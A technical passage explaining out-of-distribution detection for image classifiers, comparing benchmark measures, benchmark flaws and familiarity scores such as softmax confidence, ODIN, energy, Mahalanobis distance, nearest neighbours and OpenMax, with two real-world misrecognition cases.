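Rangoli and microscope images differed from their group's pattern substantially more than images of cats, dogs and cars differed from theirs. Their labels were also scattered. The most common label covered only 12 to 22 percent of the images, depending on the group and the network, and the five most common covered 37 to 63 percent, compared with 89 to 99 percent for cats, dogs and cars. For these familiar groups, Ponde and colleagues merged related labels, such as dog breeds, which may explain part of this difference.

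The rangoli images are scattered across many unrelated decision regions, so narrowing one region would remove only a small share of the errors. The scatter is less useful as a warning, because each image gets only one label and the pattern appears only after someone has collected a group of images. A detector could compare a single image with the patterns of the known categories, but an unusual pattern does not always mean a new kind of object. Street scenes from Turkey, for example, differed from the typical pattern of Indian ones, although both showed roads. Ponde and colleagues describe their results as indicative because the samples were small.

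### How much signal remains

The signal is often weak when unfamiliar inputs are close to known categories. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories that resemble known ones so closely that they get confident wrong labels. The dogs classified as cats are an extreme case, because cats were the only animals in the training set.

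Far inputs are usually easier to detect, but not when all the training pictures are of one type. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) report that networks trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53 percent for handwritten digits. The features that distinguish a medical scan from a digit are the same for every category in the training set, so they don't help separate the categories. Valdenegro-Toro's description of far inputs as very easy to detect does not hold for such networks.

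Yang and colleagues prove that a network loses this information completely if it keeps as little as possible about the input while still predicting the label. Real networks rarely compress that far. A comparison of two networks from the same study, averaged over several collections of a single type, shows how the source of the features affects near and far inputs:

| Features | FPR95, unrelated pictures | FPR95, withheld categories of the same type |
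|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, used without retraining | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then retrained on one type | 38.9% | 61.8% |

DINOv2's broad features detect nearly all the unrelated pictures but miss most of the withheld categories. Retraining on one type makes near inputs somewhat easier to detect and far inputs much harder.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured how varied a network's features remain after ordinary training. On six of eight collections, the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 effectively varied in about as many directions as there were categories. Features stayed much more diverse on the other two collections, of rocks and household waste, where the pictures within each category were very varied. On nearly every split of the data, unfamiliar inputs had stronger features outside the main directions than familiar inputs did.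 Common scores give these directions little influence, so an input far from the training data can have detectably different features and still be accepted. A withheld category of the same type shares the scanner, texture or style of the training pictures, so the detector must rely on whatever category features the network learned.

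## Measuring confident misrecognition

The detection results so far have mostly been AUROC and FPR95 figures, and these two measures can rank methods differently. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, averaged results over 11 ImageNet networks, using unfamiliar pictures close to the known categories. Softmax confidence had a better AUROC than the largest logit, 0.772 against 0.755. But at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar pictures, it accepted more of the unfamiliar ones, 73.2 against 70.8 percent.

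### What each measure counts

The simplest measure is the mean confidence on inputs that belong to none of the categories, but an average can hide very different behaviour. A mean of 0.6 may come from inputs that all score 0.6, or from a set in which half score 0.99 and half score 0.21. A threshold of 0.9 would reject every input in the first set but accept half of the second.

AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. It summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

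FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when 95 percent of familiar ones are accepted, reflects a single threshold. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested a large image network on two collections. The best AUROC was almost the same on both, 0.842 and 0.833, but the best FPR95 was 65.0 percent on one and 48.2 percent on the other. They also calculated that with n unfamiliar pictures, the standard error of FPR95 is at most 1/(2√n), or just under 2 percentage points for 655 pictures.

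FPR95 has two meanings. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats unfamiliar inputs as the "positives", so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs rejected by a threshold that detects 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. FPR95 figures from the two conventions are not comparable, but AUROC is the same in both.

The low-and-high sensor shows how much any of these numbers depends on the test set. Compare the new objects centred on 3, described earlier, with another new kind whose readings are bunched around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With softmax confidence as the familiarity score, the results are:

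| Measure | New objects around 3 | New objects around 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| AUROC | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| FPR95 | 99.9% | 30% |

The mean confidence on familiar objects is 0.84. An AUROC of 0.08 means that a new object around 3 looks more familiar than a known object 92 percent of the time. Both columns use the same classifier with the same recognition intervals, so a good score on one test set is weak evidence of how wide the intervals are elsewhere.

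A single threshold can also hide uneven errors. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) studies systems that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. In an artificial example from the paper, a distance score runs 10 points higher for small boxes than for large ones. At either size, unfamiliar objects score 2 points higher than familiar ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With one threshold for all boxes, the system rejects 10 percent of small familiar objects and no large objects, familiar or unfamiliar. The overall FPR95 is 62 percent. With a separate threshold for each size, FPR95 falls to 36 percent and AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.92.

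AUROC and FPR95 also don't measure whether the classifier labels familiar inputs correctly. For every threshold, the open-set classification curve plots the share of familiar inputs that the classifier both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. For the sensor, the curve cannot rise above 0.84, because the classifier mislabels 16 percent of familiar objects even when it rejects nothing. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a training method called G-ODIN had an AUROC of 0.857 on far unfamiliar inputs, compared with 0.778 for softmax confidence after ordinary training. But its accuracy on the known categories was 74.5 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for ordinary training. Of the three measures, only the open-set curve would reflect that loss. The curve does not distinguish familiar inputs that the classifier rejected from those it mislabeled.

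Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. The usual version sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ_j (n_j / N) · |accuracy_j − mean confidence_j|

where n_j is the number of predictions in bin j. For inputs that belong to no category, the accuracy in every bin is zero, so the calibration error is simply the mean confidence. In a mixed stream these inputs can almost disappear from the total. If 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar with a mean confidence of 0.9, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the overall calibration error is only 0.009.

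### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The consequences of using a detector depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which AUROC and FPR95 do not take into account. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1 percent are unfamiliar. Its threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs, and its FPR95 is 40 percent.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 940,500 | 4,000 |
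| Rejected | 49,500 | 6,000 |

Of the 55,500 rejections, 89 percent are wrong. A person who reviews every rejected input will look at about nine for each unfamiliar one they find. Another 4,000 unfamiliar inputs pass without a check.

Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would reject 49,500 familiar inputs at this threshold, and 83 percent of its rejections would be wrong. A threshold that accepts 99 percent of familiar inputs would cut the wrong rejections to 9,900, but it might also accept more unfamiliar inputs, and FPR95 doesn't indicate how many. If 10 percent of the inputs were unfamiliar instead of 1 percent, only 43 percent of the rejections at the original threshold would be wrong. An engineer therefore needs to know roughly how common unfamiliar inputs are and how much harm each kind of error does.

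### How benchmarks are built

The simplest test withholds some categories of a dataset from training and uses them as unfamiliar inputs, as Valdenegro-Toro describes. The more common approach, according to *OpenOOD* (2022), treats one whole dataset as familiar and uses other datasets that share no categories with it as unfamiliar inputs. The benchmark's near sets differ from the familiar data only in what they show, while its far sets also differ visibly in style.

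Zhang and colleagues extended it to 40 methods and larger collections. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are so diverse that they found it hard to decide by meaning what counts as near, so they grouped the test sets by how hard they were for detectors. The near sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 pictures from 980 other categories, and NINCO, described below. The far sets are iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. High scores on these far sets are therefore partly due to the grouping.

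Most test sets in earlier papers fall into the far group, and some were so easy that they measured very little. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older sets because obvious artefacts made their pictures easy to identify as unfamiliar.

### Known objects in the "unfamiliar" set

A test picture counts as unfamiliar only if it shows nothing from the known categories, even in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from each of the common ImageNet test sets and found that many failed this condition:

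| Test set | Pictures showing a known category |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some categories overlapped in meaning, like "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other pictures contained a known object by chance, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures.

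Benchmarks of unfamiliar pictures penalise good networks when those pictures also contain known objects. In one photograph of a flying fox, an animal that ImageNet lacks, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the same picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. On the Species dataset, more than 85 percent of one strong detector's apparent errors were pictures that contained a known object. A perfect detector that accepts 95 percent of pictures with known objects would still have an FPR95 (the share of supposedly unfamiliar pictures it accepts) of about 54 percent on that dataset.

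Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid this. They checked each of its 5,879 pictures by hand and sorted them into 64 categories. The sorting also revealed differences between categories that an average would hide. Their best detector missed 98 percent of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions, and 84 percent of donuts, which they mistake for bagels. A similar network trained to name fur seals recognised 92 percent of them, so the pictures contain enough information to identify the animals.

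The tests also included simple artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey frames, which a camera fault could produce. A ConvNeXt network with the Mahalanobis score accepted all of these plain frames, although softmax confidence rejected them. Scores based on features were usually the best on NINCO photographs but often failed these much simpler tests, a weakness that an average over photographs would not show.

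### Detectors that recognise the test set

Many detectors have adjustable settings, which earlier researchers sometimes chose using the test pictures. Zhang and colleagues introduced separate validation pictures from categories that do not occur in the test. But for ImageNet these pictures come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test sets, so a detector's settings can still be tuned to that collection.

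Lee and Kang measured how much this matters. They trained detectors on half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested them on the other half, the usual check. Then they trained the same kind of detector on the other unfamiliar datasets and tested it on the same pictures. For a linear detector that used all the features, the results were:

| Known categories from | FPR95, same dataset | FPR95, new dataset |
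|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.0% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.2% | 79.8% |

The first column would look like an excellent detector, but much of what it had learned was how to recognise one particular dataset. Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. Let Δ be the arrow from the average of the familiar features to the average of the unfamiliar test set, with distances measured relative to the spread of the features. A linear detector trained on that set points along Δ and separates the two groups by its full length. A detector trained on other sets points in their shared direction, at an angle θ to Δ, so the separation shrinks by

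‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ)

The cosine averaged 0.42 for detectors that could use the identity of the nearest category, so more than half of the separation disappeared. It averaged 0.91 for detectors that received only the pattern of distances, without the category each distance belonged to. The formula requires only the detector's training data, and its predictions closely matched the measured losses across 274 combinations of network and input.

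Lee and Kang got practically the same AUROC whether they chose a single constant on the benchmark's validation set or on other datasets, so this modest amount of tuning did no harm.

Lee and colleagues point out a related weakness in the standard benchmark for object detection. Its familiar and unfamiliar pictures come from different datasets, so a score might separate them by scene or photographic style without using the object. They cite an analysis in which VOS, a well-known method, lost most of its advantage once both groups came from the same dataset.

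### Categories already seen in pretraining

A network may also have learned the "unknown" categories before the test. As described earlier, this inflated some results on ImageNet-OOD, which comes from ImageNet-21K, as do SSB-hard and several other ImageNet test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for the same effect in NINCO and found no substantial difference between categories that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that do not. Most NINCO categories come from other sources, which may explain why this finding differs from the ImageNet-OOD results.

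Broad pretraining is still a real advantage if the system will meet those same categories in use.

### Current results on near and far sets

Lee and Kang published one of the latest broad comparisons in October 2026. They tested 11 publicly available ImageNet networks on the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis score computed after scaling all feature vectors to the same length. Their own score, VarRatio, also depends on how much the distances to the different categories vary.

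| Score | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.772 | 73.2% | 0.852 | 53.6% |
| Largest logit | 0.755 | 70.8% | 0.844 | 50.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.799 | 64.0% | 0.923 | 34.4% |
| VarRatio | 0.820 | 60.4% | 0.938 | 29.5% |

None of these scores requires examples of unfamiliar inputs. Even the best accepts three in five near pictures and three in ten far ones. The near figures weight SSB-hard and NINCO equally, and SSB-hard contains known objects that probably make the near results look worse than they should. These objects may also hide some of the progress, since better networks recognise more of them.

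The ranking does not hold on CIFAR-100, where VarRatio had the highest AUROC on the far sets (0.828) but softmax confidence beat it on the near sets (0.781 to 0.765). Softmax confidence even did worse on the far sets (0.750) than on the near ones. Zhang and colleagues had already found in 2023 that no method was best in every case. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports large gains on far sets, especially Textures, but a consistent loss on SSB-hard.

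Stronger networks do much better on some sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined EVA02-L, a transformer with 305 million parameters, with 21 detectors and reported the best FPR95 for each test set:

| Test set | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

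These figures somewhat overstate how well detection works in practice, because nobody can pick the best detector for unfamiliar inputs before they arrive. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD.

Fi-ImageNet-1k, the hardest set, consists of 655 mislabeled pictures from the ImageNet validation set, such as one of a fish, the Denison barb, labeled "electric ray". Annotators established that each picture shows something outside the 1,000 categories. Because the pictures come from the same source as the familiar ones, a detector cannot rely on a difference in style. They are also unusually difficult because people had already accepted them as members of a known category. No combination of network and detector had an FPR95 below 51 percent, and the best result for a network with a fixed set of output categories was 64.4 percent.

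### New members of known categories

Some unfamiliar inputs belong to a known category, and a network should recognise them. Li and Hoiem (2018) studied such cases with a ResNet-18 in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*. They trained it to recognise gender from the faces of people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on younger and older people. They also trained it to distinguish cats from dogs and tested it on breeds it had not seen. In a third task, it sorted animals into mammals, birds, fishes, and reptiles and amphibians, and the test again used new kinds of animals.

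| Task | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.8% | 14.7% | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Cat or dog | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.010 | 0.078 |
| Animal group | 10.4% | 29.1% | 0.048 | 0.187 |

Classifiers can be expected to make more errors on new breeds, but the larger problem is that their confidence did not fall enough to match. Li and Hoiem also measured E99, the error rate among predictions with at least 99 percent confidence, which should stay below 1 percent in a well-calibrated classifier. In the gender task, these predictions were 12 times more likely to be wrong for people outside the training ages.

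Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error for gender by 73 percent on familiar faces but by only 20 percent on unfamiliar ones. Li and Hoiem chose the temperature using familiar validation pictures, and it was too small for unfamiliar ones. Averaging ten calibrated networks worked best overall. On the new kinds of animals, it reduced the calibration error from 0.187 to 0.080, compared with 0.118 for a single calibrated network.

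They also tried lowering confidence more for inputs that looked novel. The tuning procedure usually gave novelty zero weight, perhaps because the validation pictures contained too little of it. When they included unfamiliar faces in the tuning, the method outperformed the others they compared on the gender task, but designers rarely have such examples in advance.

As in the watermelon example, a "dog" region that fits tightly around the training breeds would reject new members of the category. The standard benchmarks do not penalise this because all their familiar test pictures resemble the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a "full-spectrum" test, in which blurred pictures, drawings and newly collected photographs of the known categories also count as familiar. They found that this test was a significant challenge for all current approaches.

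### Two cases from use

In tests by Lee and colleagues, an object detector trained without giraffes labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. Errors in deployed systems are harder to interpret because the public usually learns the outcome but not the confidence scores.

On 20 October 2025, an AI gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's crisp packet as a possible weapon. According to the principal's letter to families, school security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal nevertheless reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers handcuffed and searched the student but found no gun. Omnilert, which supplies the system, said it had worked as intended by passing a possible threat to people for verification.

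The system mistook something else for a gun, as it would if its "gun" region were too broad. But the same error could come from an ordinary boundary between guns and other hand-held objects, or from a deliberately low alert threshold. Distinguishing these causes would require the alert's score and the training data. If one object in a million on camera is a gun, a detector that catches every gun and mistakes one in 100,000 other objects for a gun still produces about ten false alerts for each real one. A single false alert is therefore weak evidence that the "gun" region is too broad. The harm also depended on what people did after the review.

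The other case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle under automated control killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, published in 2019, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It had a pedestrian category but was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its label for her changed several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

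The Uber crash shows what can happen when designers leave a common situation out of a system's categories and assumptions, but it is less clearly a case of confident misrecognition. The changing labels suggest an input near several boundaries rather than deep inside one region, and the published timeline does not include confidence figures. The system could label an object "other", which is a form of rejection, but when it gave the pedestrian that label, it treated her as stationary. Each change of label also discarded the record of her earlier movement, which made her path harder to predict. The National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. A narrower "vehicle" region might have produced "other" sooner, but that would not have helped unless the system also slowed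 down for objects it could not identify.

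## Narrowing the region of a trained network

The usual way to narrow a network's regions without retraining it is to add a familiarity score and a threshold. The network still picks a category, but the system rejects the input if its score s(x) is below the threshold t. Each region shrinks to the part where s(x) is at least t, and the boundaries between known categories do not move. How much this helps depends on the shape of the set that the score accepts, which is unbounded for several widely used scores.

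### Setting the threshold

An engineer computes the score for familiar inputs that the network did not train on, then chooses t so that the detector accepts a fixed share of them, usually 95 percent. With 1,000 such inputs, it rejects the 50 with the lowest scores. The same rule works for distances, except that the detector rejects the largest values. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts the distances of n reference examples in ascending order and uses the one in position n(1 − α) as the limit, where α is the share of familiar inputs the user is willing to reject. If the reference examples come from the training set, the limit may be too strict, because a network tends to pack their features more tightly than those of new familiar inputs.

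The procedure fixes the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects. Because it uses no unfamiliar inputs, it doesn't determine how many of those the detector accepts.

A single threshold also applies the same cutoff to every category, although some categories are compact in feature space and others are spread out. When Chen and colleagues replaced the separate thresholds in one version of their aircraft detector with a single one, the detector accepted 58 percent of confidently classified unknown pictures, up from 24 percent. The single threshold was also slightly looser, rejecting 65 percent of familiar pictures instead of 70, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

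### Softmax confidence and temperature

The simplest score is softmax confidence. On the low-and-high sensor, a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar objects rejects only readings within about 0.1 of zero. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe the accepted set as a box that restricts only the predicted category's probability, which must lie between the threshold and 1. They trained a network on three kinds of clothing and plotted its probabilities for those and a fourth kind. The network mostly gave the new items probabilities close to 0 or 1, as it did for the familiar ones, so only a very high threshold would reject them.

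Temperature scaling on familiar data divides the logits by a constant T to improve calibration, but it does not give a region an outer edge either. With two categories, T does not change how inputs rank by confidence, so a threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar inputs accepts the same set as before. If the engineer instead keeps a fixed minimum confidence of 0.9 on the sensor, T = 2 moves the inner edge of "high" from 1.1 to 2.2. The detector then rejects more of the ambiguous readings but still accepts a reading of 10.

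With three or more categories, temperature can change the order, and a detector called ODIN makes use of this. If f_max is the largest of N logits, the confidence at temperature T is

S(x; T) = 1 / Σ exp(−(f_max − f_i)/T)

where the sum runs over all N categories. For a very large T this is close to 1 / (N − G/T), where G is the sum of the gaps between the largest logit and the others. The score then ranks inputs by their average gap. Suppose a picture of a dog has a logit gap of 1 to "cat" and 10 to "truck", while an unfamiliar picture has a gap of 2 to both of the other categories. At T = 1 the unfamiliar picture gets the higher confidence, 0.79 against 0.73. At T = 1,000 the order reverses, because the dog's average gap is 5.5 and the other picture's is 2. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced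 ODIN and found this pattern in real networks. Familiar pictures tended to have more widely spread logits, probably because some known categories resemble each other and others do not.

ODIN also changes each picture slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ indicates how the confidence responds to each pixel value, and ε is a small step, such as 0.0012. The change raises the confidence of every picture, but typically more for familiar ones, whose gradients tend to be larger. In one test, a network learned 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 categories. The table gives the FPR95 for three kinds of unfamiliar input:

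| Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax confidence | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, uniform | 100% | 0.9% |
| Crops from Tiny ImageNet | 72.9% | 22.7% |
| The other 20 CIFAR-100 categories | 84.1% | 81.1% |

ODIN rejected almost all the noise but helped little with the withheld categories. Its settings were also tuned on 1,000 pictures from each unfamiliar collection, which a designer would not normally have, although Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning pictures mattered little.

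The accepted set is still unbounded, because a category's lead over the others, and therefore the average gap, can grow without limit along a ray. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) still uses the average gap as a score, under the name LogitGap, but omits the change to the input.

### Energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps it. At T = 1 the energy is

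E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_i)

A low energy indicates a familiar input, so detectors use −E as the familiarity score. It is always slightly larger than the largest logit, and the difference is −log of the softmax confidence. Three sets of logits show how the two scores can disagree:

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | 10.0 |
| (2, −8, −8) | 0.9999 | 2.0 |
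| (10, 10, 0) | 0.50 | 10.7 |

An energy threshold of 5 separates the first two rows, which have the same softmax confidence. It also accepts the third, because strong evidence for two categories counts as familiar. Energy is therefore a poor replacement for softmax confidence for rejecting ambiguous inputs.

Liu and colleagues give a real pair of this kind. A network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test picture and 0.99 to a photographed house number. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Using energy instead of confidence lowered the average FPR95 across six unfamiliar collections from 51.0 to 33.0 percent, but the AUROC on the Textures collection worsened from 0.885 to 0.852.

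They argue that energy, unlike softmax confidence, follows the density of the inputs, meaning how common each input is. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged but shifts the energy by that amount, and the amount can differ from input to input. On the sensor, two networks could produce identical probabilities for every reading from different logits:

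| Logits for "high" and "low" | Negative energy at x = 1 | Negative energy at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x and −x | 1.1 | 10.0 |
| −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2 | 0.1 | −40.5 |

The second network's energy follows the density, so a threshold on it would reject the reading of 10. The first network's energy makes that reading look more familiar than any typical object. Both networks have the same training loss, so any link between energy and density must come from something other than the loss, such as the weaker features that Dietterich and Guyer observed for unfamiliar objects. In a ReLU network, the largest logit usually grows along a ray, as in the first row, and the region stays open.

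### Clipping extreme activations

A few very strong features can give an unfamiliar input a high logit. ReAct, a method that Sun, Guo and Li introduced in 2021, limits their influence by replacing each feature h with

min(h, c)

before the last layer computes the logits. The limit c typically lies just above about 90 percent of the values that familiar inputs produce. The detector then applies another score, usually energy, to the new logits.

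Suppose a category's logit is the sum of two features, each feature is clipped at 1, and the detector accepts inputs with a logit of at least 1.5. A familiar input with features 0.9 and 0.8 has a logit of 1.7 and passes. Clipping lowers the logit of an unfamiliar input with features 6 and 0 from 6 to 1, so the detector rejects it. But an input with features 6 and 5 has a clipped logit of 2 and passes, as does one with features 600 and 500. Clipping caps the logit but doesn't reduce it as features grow further past the limit, so the accepted set still extends to infinity in feature space.

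### Distance in feature space

Measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples can produce a closed region. The Mahalanobis score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute the average features μ_c of each category and a table Σ of how the features vary together around these averages, which all categories share. For an input with features z, the score is

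M(x) = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest category average, measured relative to the normal spread in each direction. A difference of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but adds 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 3. The accepted set is made up of one ellipsoid (a stretched ball) per category, all with the same size and orientation.

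On the sensor, distance and softmax confidence have opposite weaknesses. With thresholds that accept 95 percent of familiar objects, they treat the two kinds of new object from earlier as follows:

| Score | Interval for "high" | Accepts of new objects around 3 | Accepts of new objects around 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | from 0.1 upwards | 99.9% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis | 0 to 2.6 | 36% | 100% |

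The ellipsoids are based on the assumption that each category's features follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Under that assumption, the category probabilities take exactly the softmax form, as they did on the sensor. Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a softmax network might therefore be roughly normal, but the softmax form doesn't guarantee this, since other distributions also lead to it. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of each category and found that they were not normally distributed.

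Their alternative makes no assumption about the distribution. It scales every feature list to length 1 and finds the training example that is k-th closest to the new input. The input passes if

‖z* − z₍ₖ₎‖ ≤ r

where z* is the new input's scaled features, z₍ₖ₎ is that neighbour's, and r is the limit set on familiar data. With k = 1, the accepted set is a collection of balls around the training examples, much like the balls that define open space. For larger k, it contains every point that has at least k training examples within r. This shape can follow a curved or divided category, but the detector has to store the features of all the training examples.

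Scaling the features to length 1 also removes information about their strength. Multiplying them by 100 leaves the score unchanged, so in the original feature space the balls become cones that extend to infinity.

Sun and colleagues compared five scores on the same CIFAR-10 network. The figures are FPR95 percentages:

| Score | House numbers | LSUN scenes | iSUN scenes | Textures | Places | Average |
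|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| ODIN | 53.8 | 10.9 | 28.4 | 55.6 | 43.4 | 38.4 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

ODIN and energy differ by at most one percentage point on every collection. This is probably because each training step raises some logits and lowers others by the same total, which keeps the average logit nearly constant. A high top logit therefore comes with a large average gap. Mahalanobis has almost the same average as these two but very different results on individual collections. The nearest-neighbours method has the best average, mainly because none of its results is very bad.

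An earlier method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, uses the neighbours' labels instead of their distance. According to cleverhans, it finds the nearest training examples at every layer of the network and counts those whose label differs from the proposed answer. The input's "credibility" is the share of a separate set of familiar examples whose count is higher. A network trained on handwritten digits classified many printed letters with medium to high softmax confidence, but all of them had low credibility.

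This works when the layers disagree about an input, as they often do for adversarial examples. It works less well for an input that is simply far from the training data. For example, the training values nearest to a sensor reading of 10 are all labelled "high", so the reading would get as much credibility as any familiar object.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced softmax with a layer called OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" category without training the network on unknown inputs. It uses the activation vector, the full list of an input's logits. Before use, the method does the following for each category:

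1. It averages the activation vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly. The result is the category's mean activation vector.
2. It measures the distance from each of these examples to the mean and keeps the largest distances, 20 in the main experiment.
3. It fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to those distances. This converts any distance d above τ into a probability that the input is an outlier for the category:

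W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

The fit supplies τ, λ and κ, and W is 0 for distances below τ. For a new input, the method ranks the categories by logit and adjusts the top α, usually 10. It multiplies the logit v_i of the category ranked i by

ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · W_i

and gives everything it removed to "unknown":

v₀ = Σ v_i (1 − ω_i)

It then applies softmax to the known categories and "unknown" together. The system rejects the input if "unknown" is the most probable or if the highest probability is below a minimum. The formula printed in the paper has the exponential term in place of W, which would penalise typical inputs instead of outliers, but the paper's text describes the version given above.

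Suppose a network with 1,000 categories gives one of them a logit of 10 and the rest 0, so the softmax confidence is 0.96. If the input has an outlier probability of 0.8 for that category, the logit is multiplied by ω₁ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. This reduces it to 2.8, and the remaining 7.2 becomes the logit for "unknown". "Unknown" then has the highest probability, 0.57, while the original category's probability drops to 0.007. With an outlier probability of 0.2, the category's logit is 8.2 and it remains the top prediction, with a probability of 0.78.

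OpenMax computes its distances from all the logits because related categories usually respond together. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead also raises the logits of other sharks and of whales. A search for a fooling image raises only the target category's probability, so the other logits typically end up far from their usual pattern. An unfamiliar shark, however, produces nearly the same pattern as a known one, and Bendale and Boult note that OpenMax will probably not reject it.

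"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 familiar photographs, 15,000 from other categories and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without any rejection. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more than 20 distances caught more unknown and fooling images but also rejected more familiar ones. The paper used a sample of unknown images to choose such settings, but not to train the network.

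Bendale and Boult also claim that OpenMax limits open space risk in activation space. As an input's activation vector moves away from a category's mean, W rises towards 1 and OpenMax moves more of the category's score to "unknown". This works as intended only if the leading logits are positive. For example, with the logits (2, −8, −8) again, α = 3, and an input so far from every mean that each W is 1, the top category keeps a score of 0.67. "Unknown" receives two thirds of 2 and one third of −8, a total of −1.33. The top category wins with a probability of 0.88, and multiplying all three logits by a constant above 1 raises that probability. The problem is less serious with 1,000 categories, because the ten largest logits are usually positive.

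Even where the bound holds, it does not carry over to pixel space, because very different inputs can have the same activation vector. The small ReLU network from earlier, with one input and two hidden units, has logits of −0.5 and 0 for every x below zero. If a typical training example of category B lies at x = −0.1, an input at −1,000,000 has the same activation vector and so lies at the same distance from the category's mean. Any ball around that vector, however small, therefore covers every input below zero. OpenMax also cannot distinguish the pairs of pictures with identical logits that Jacobsen and colleagues built. Measuring open space risk in feature space, as Bendale and Boult advocate, is reasonable for detecting unusual activations, but it does not limit the volume of pixel space that the system accepts.

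### Interval monitors

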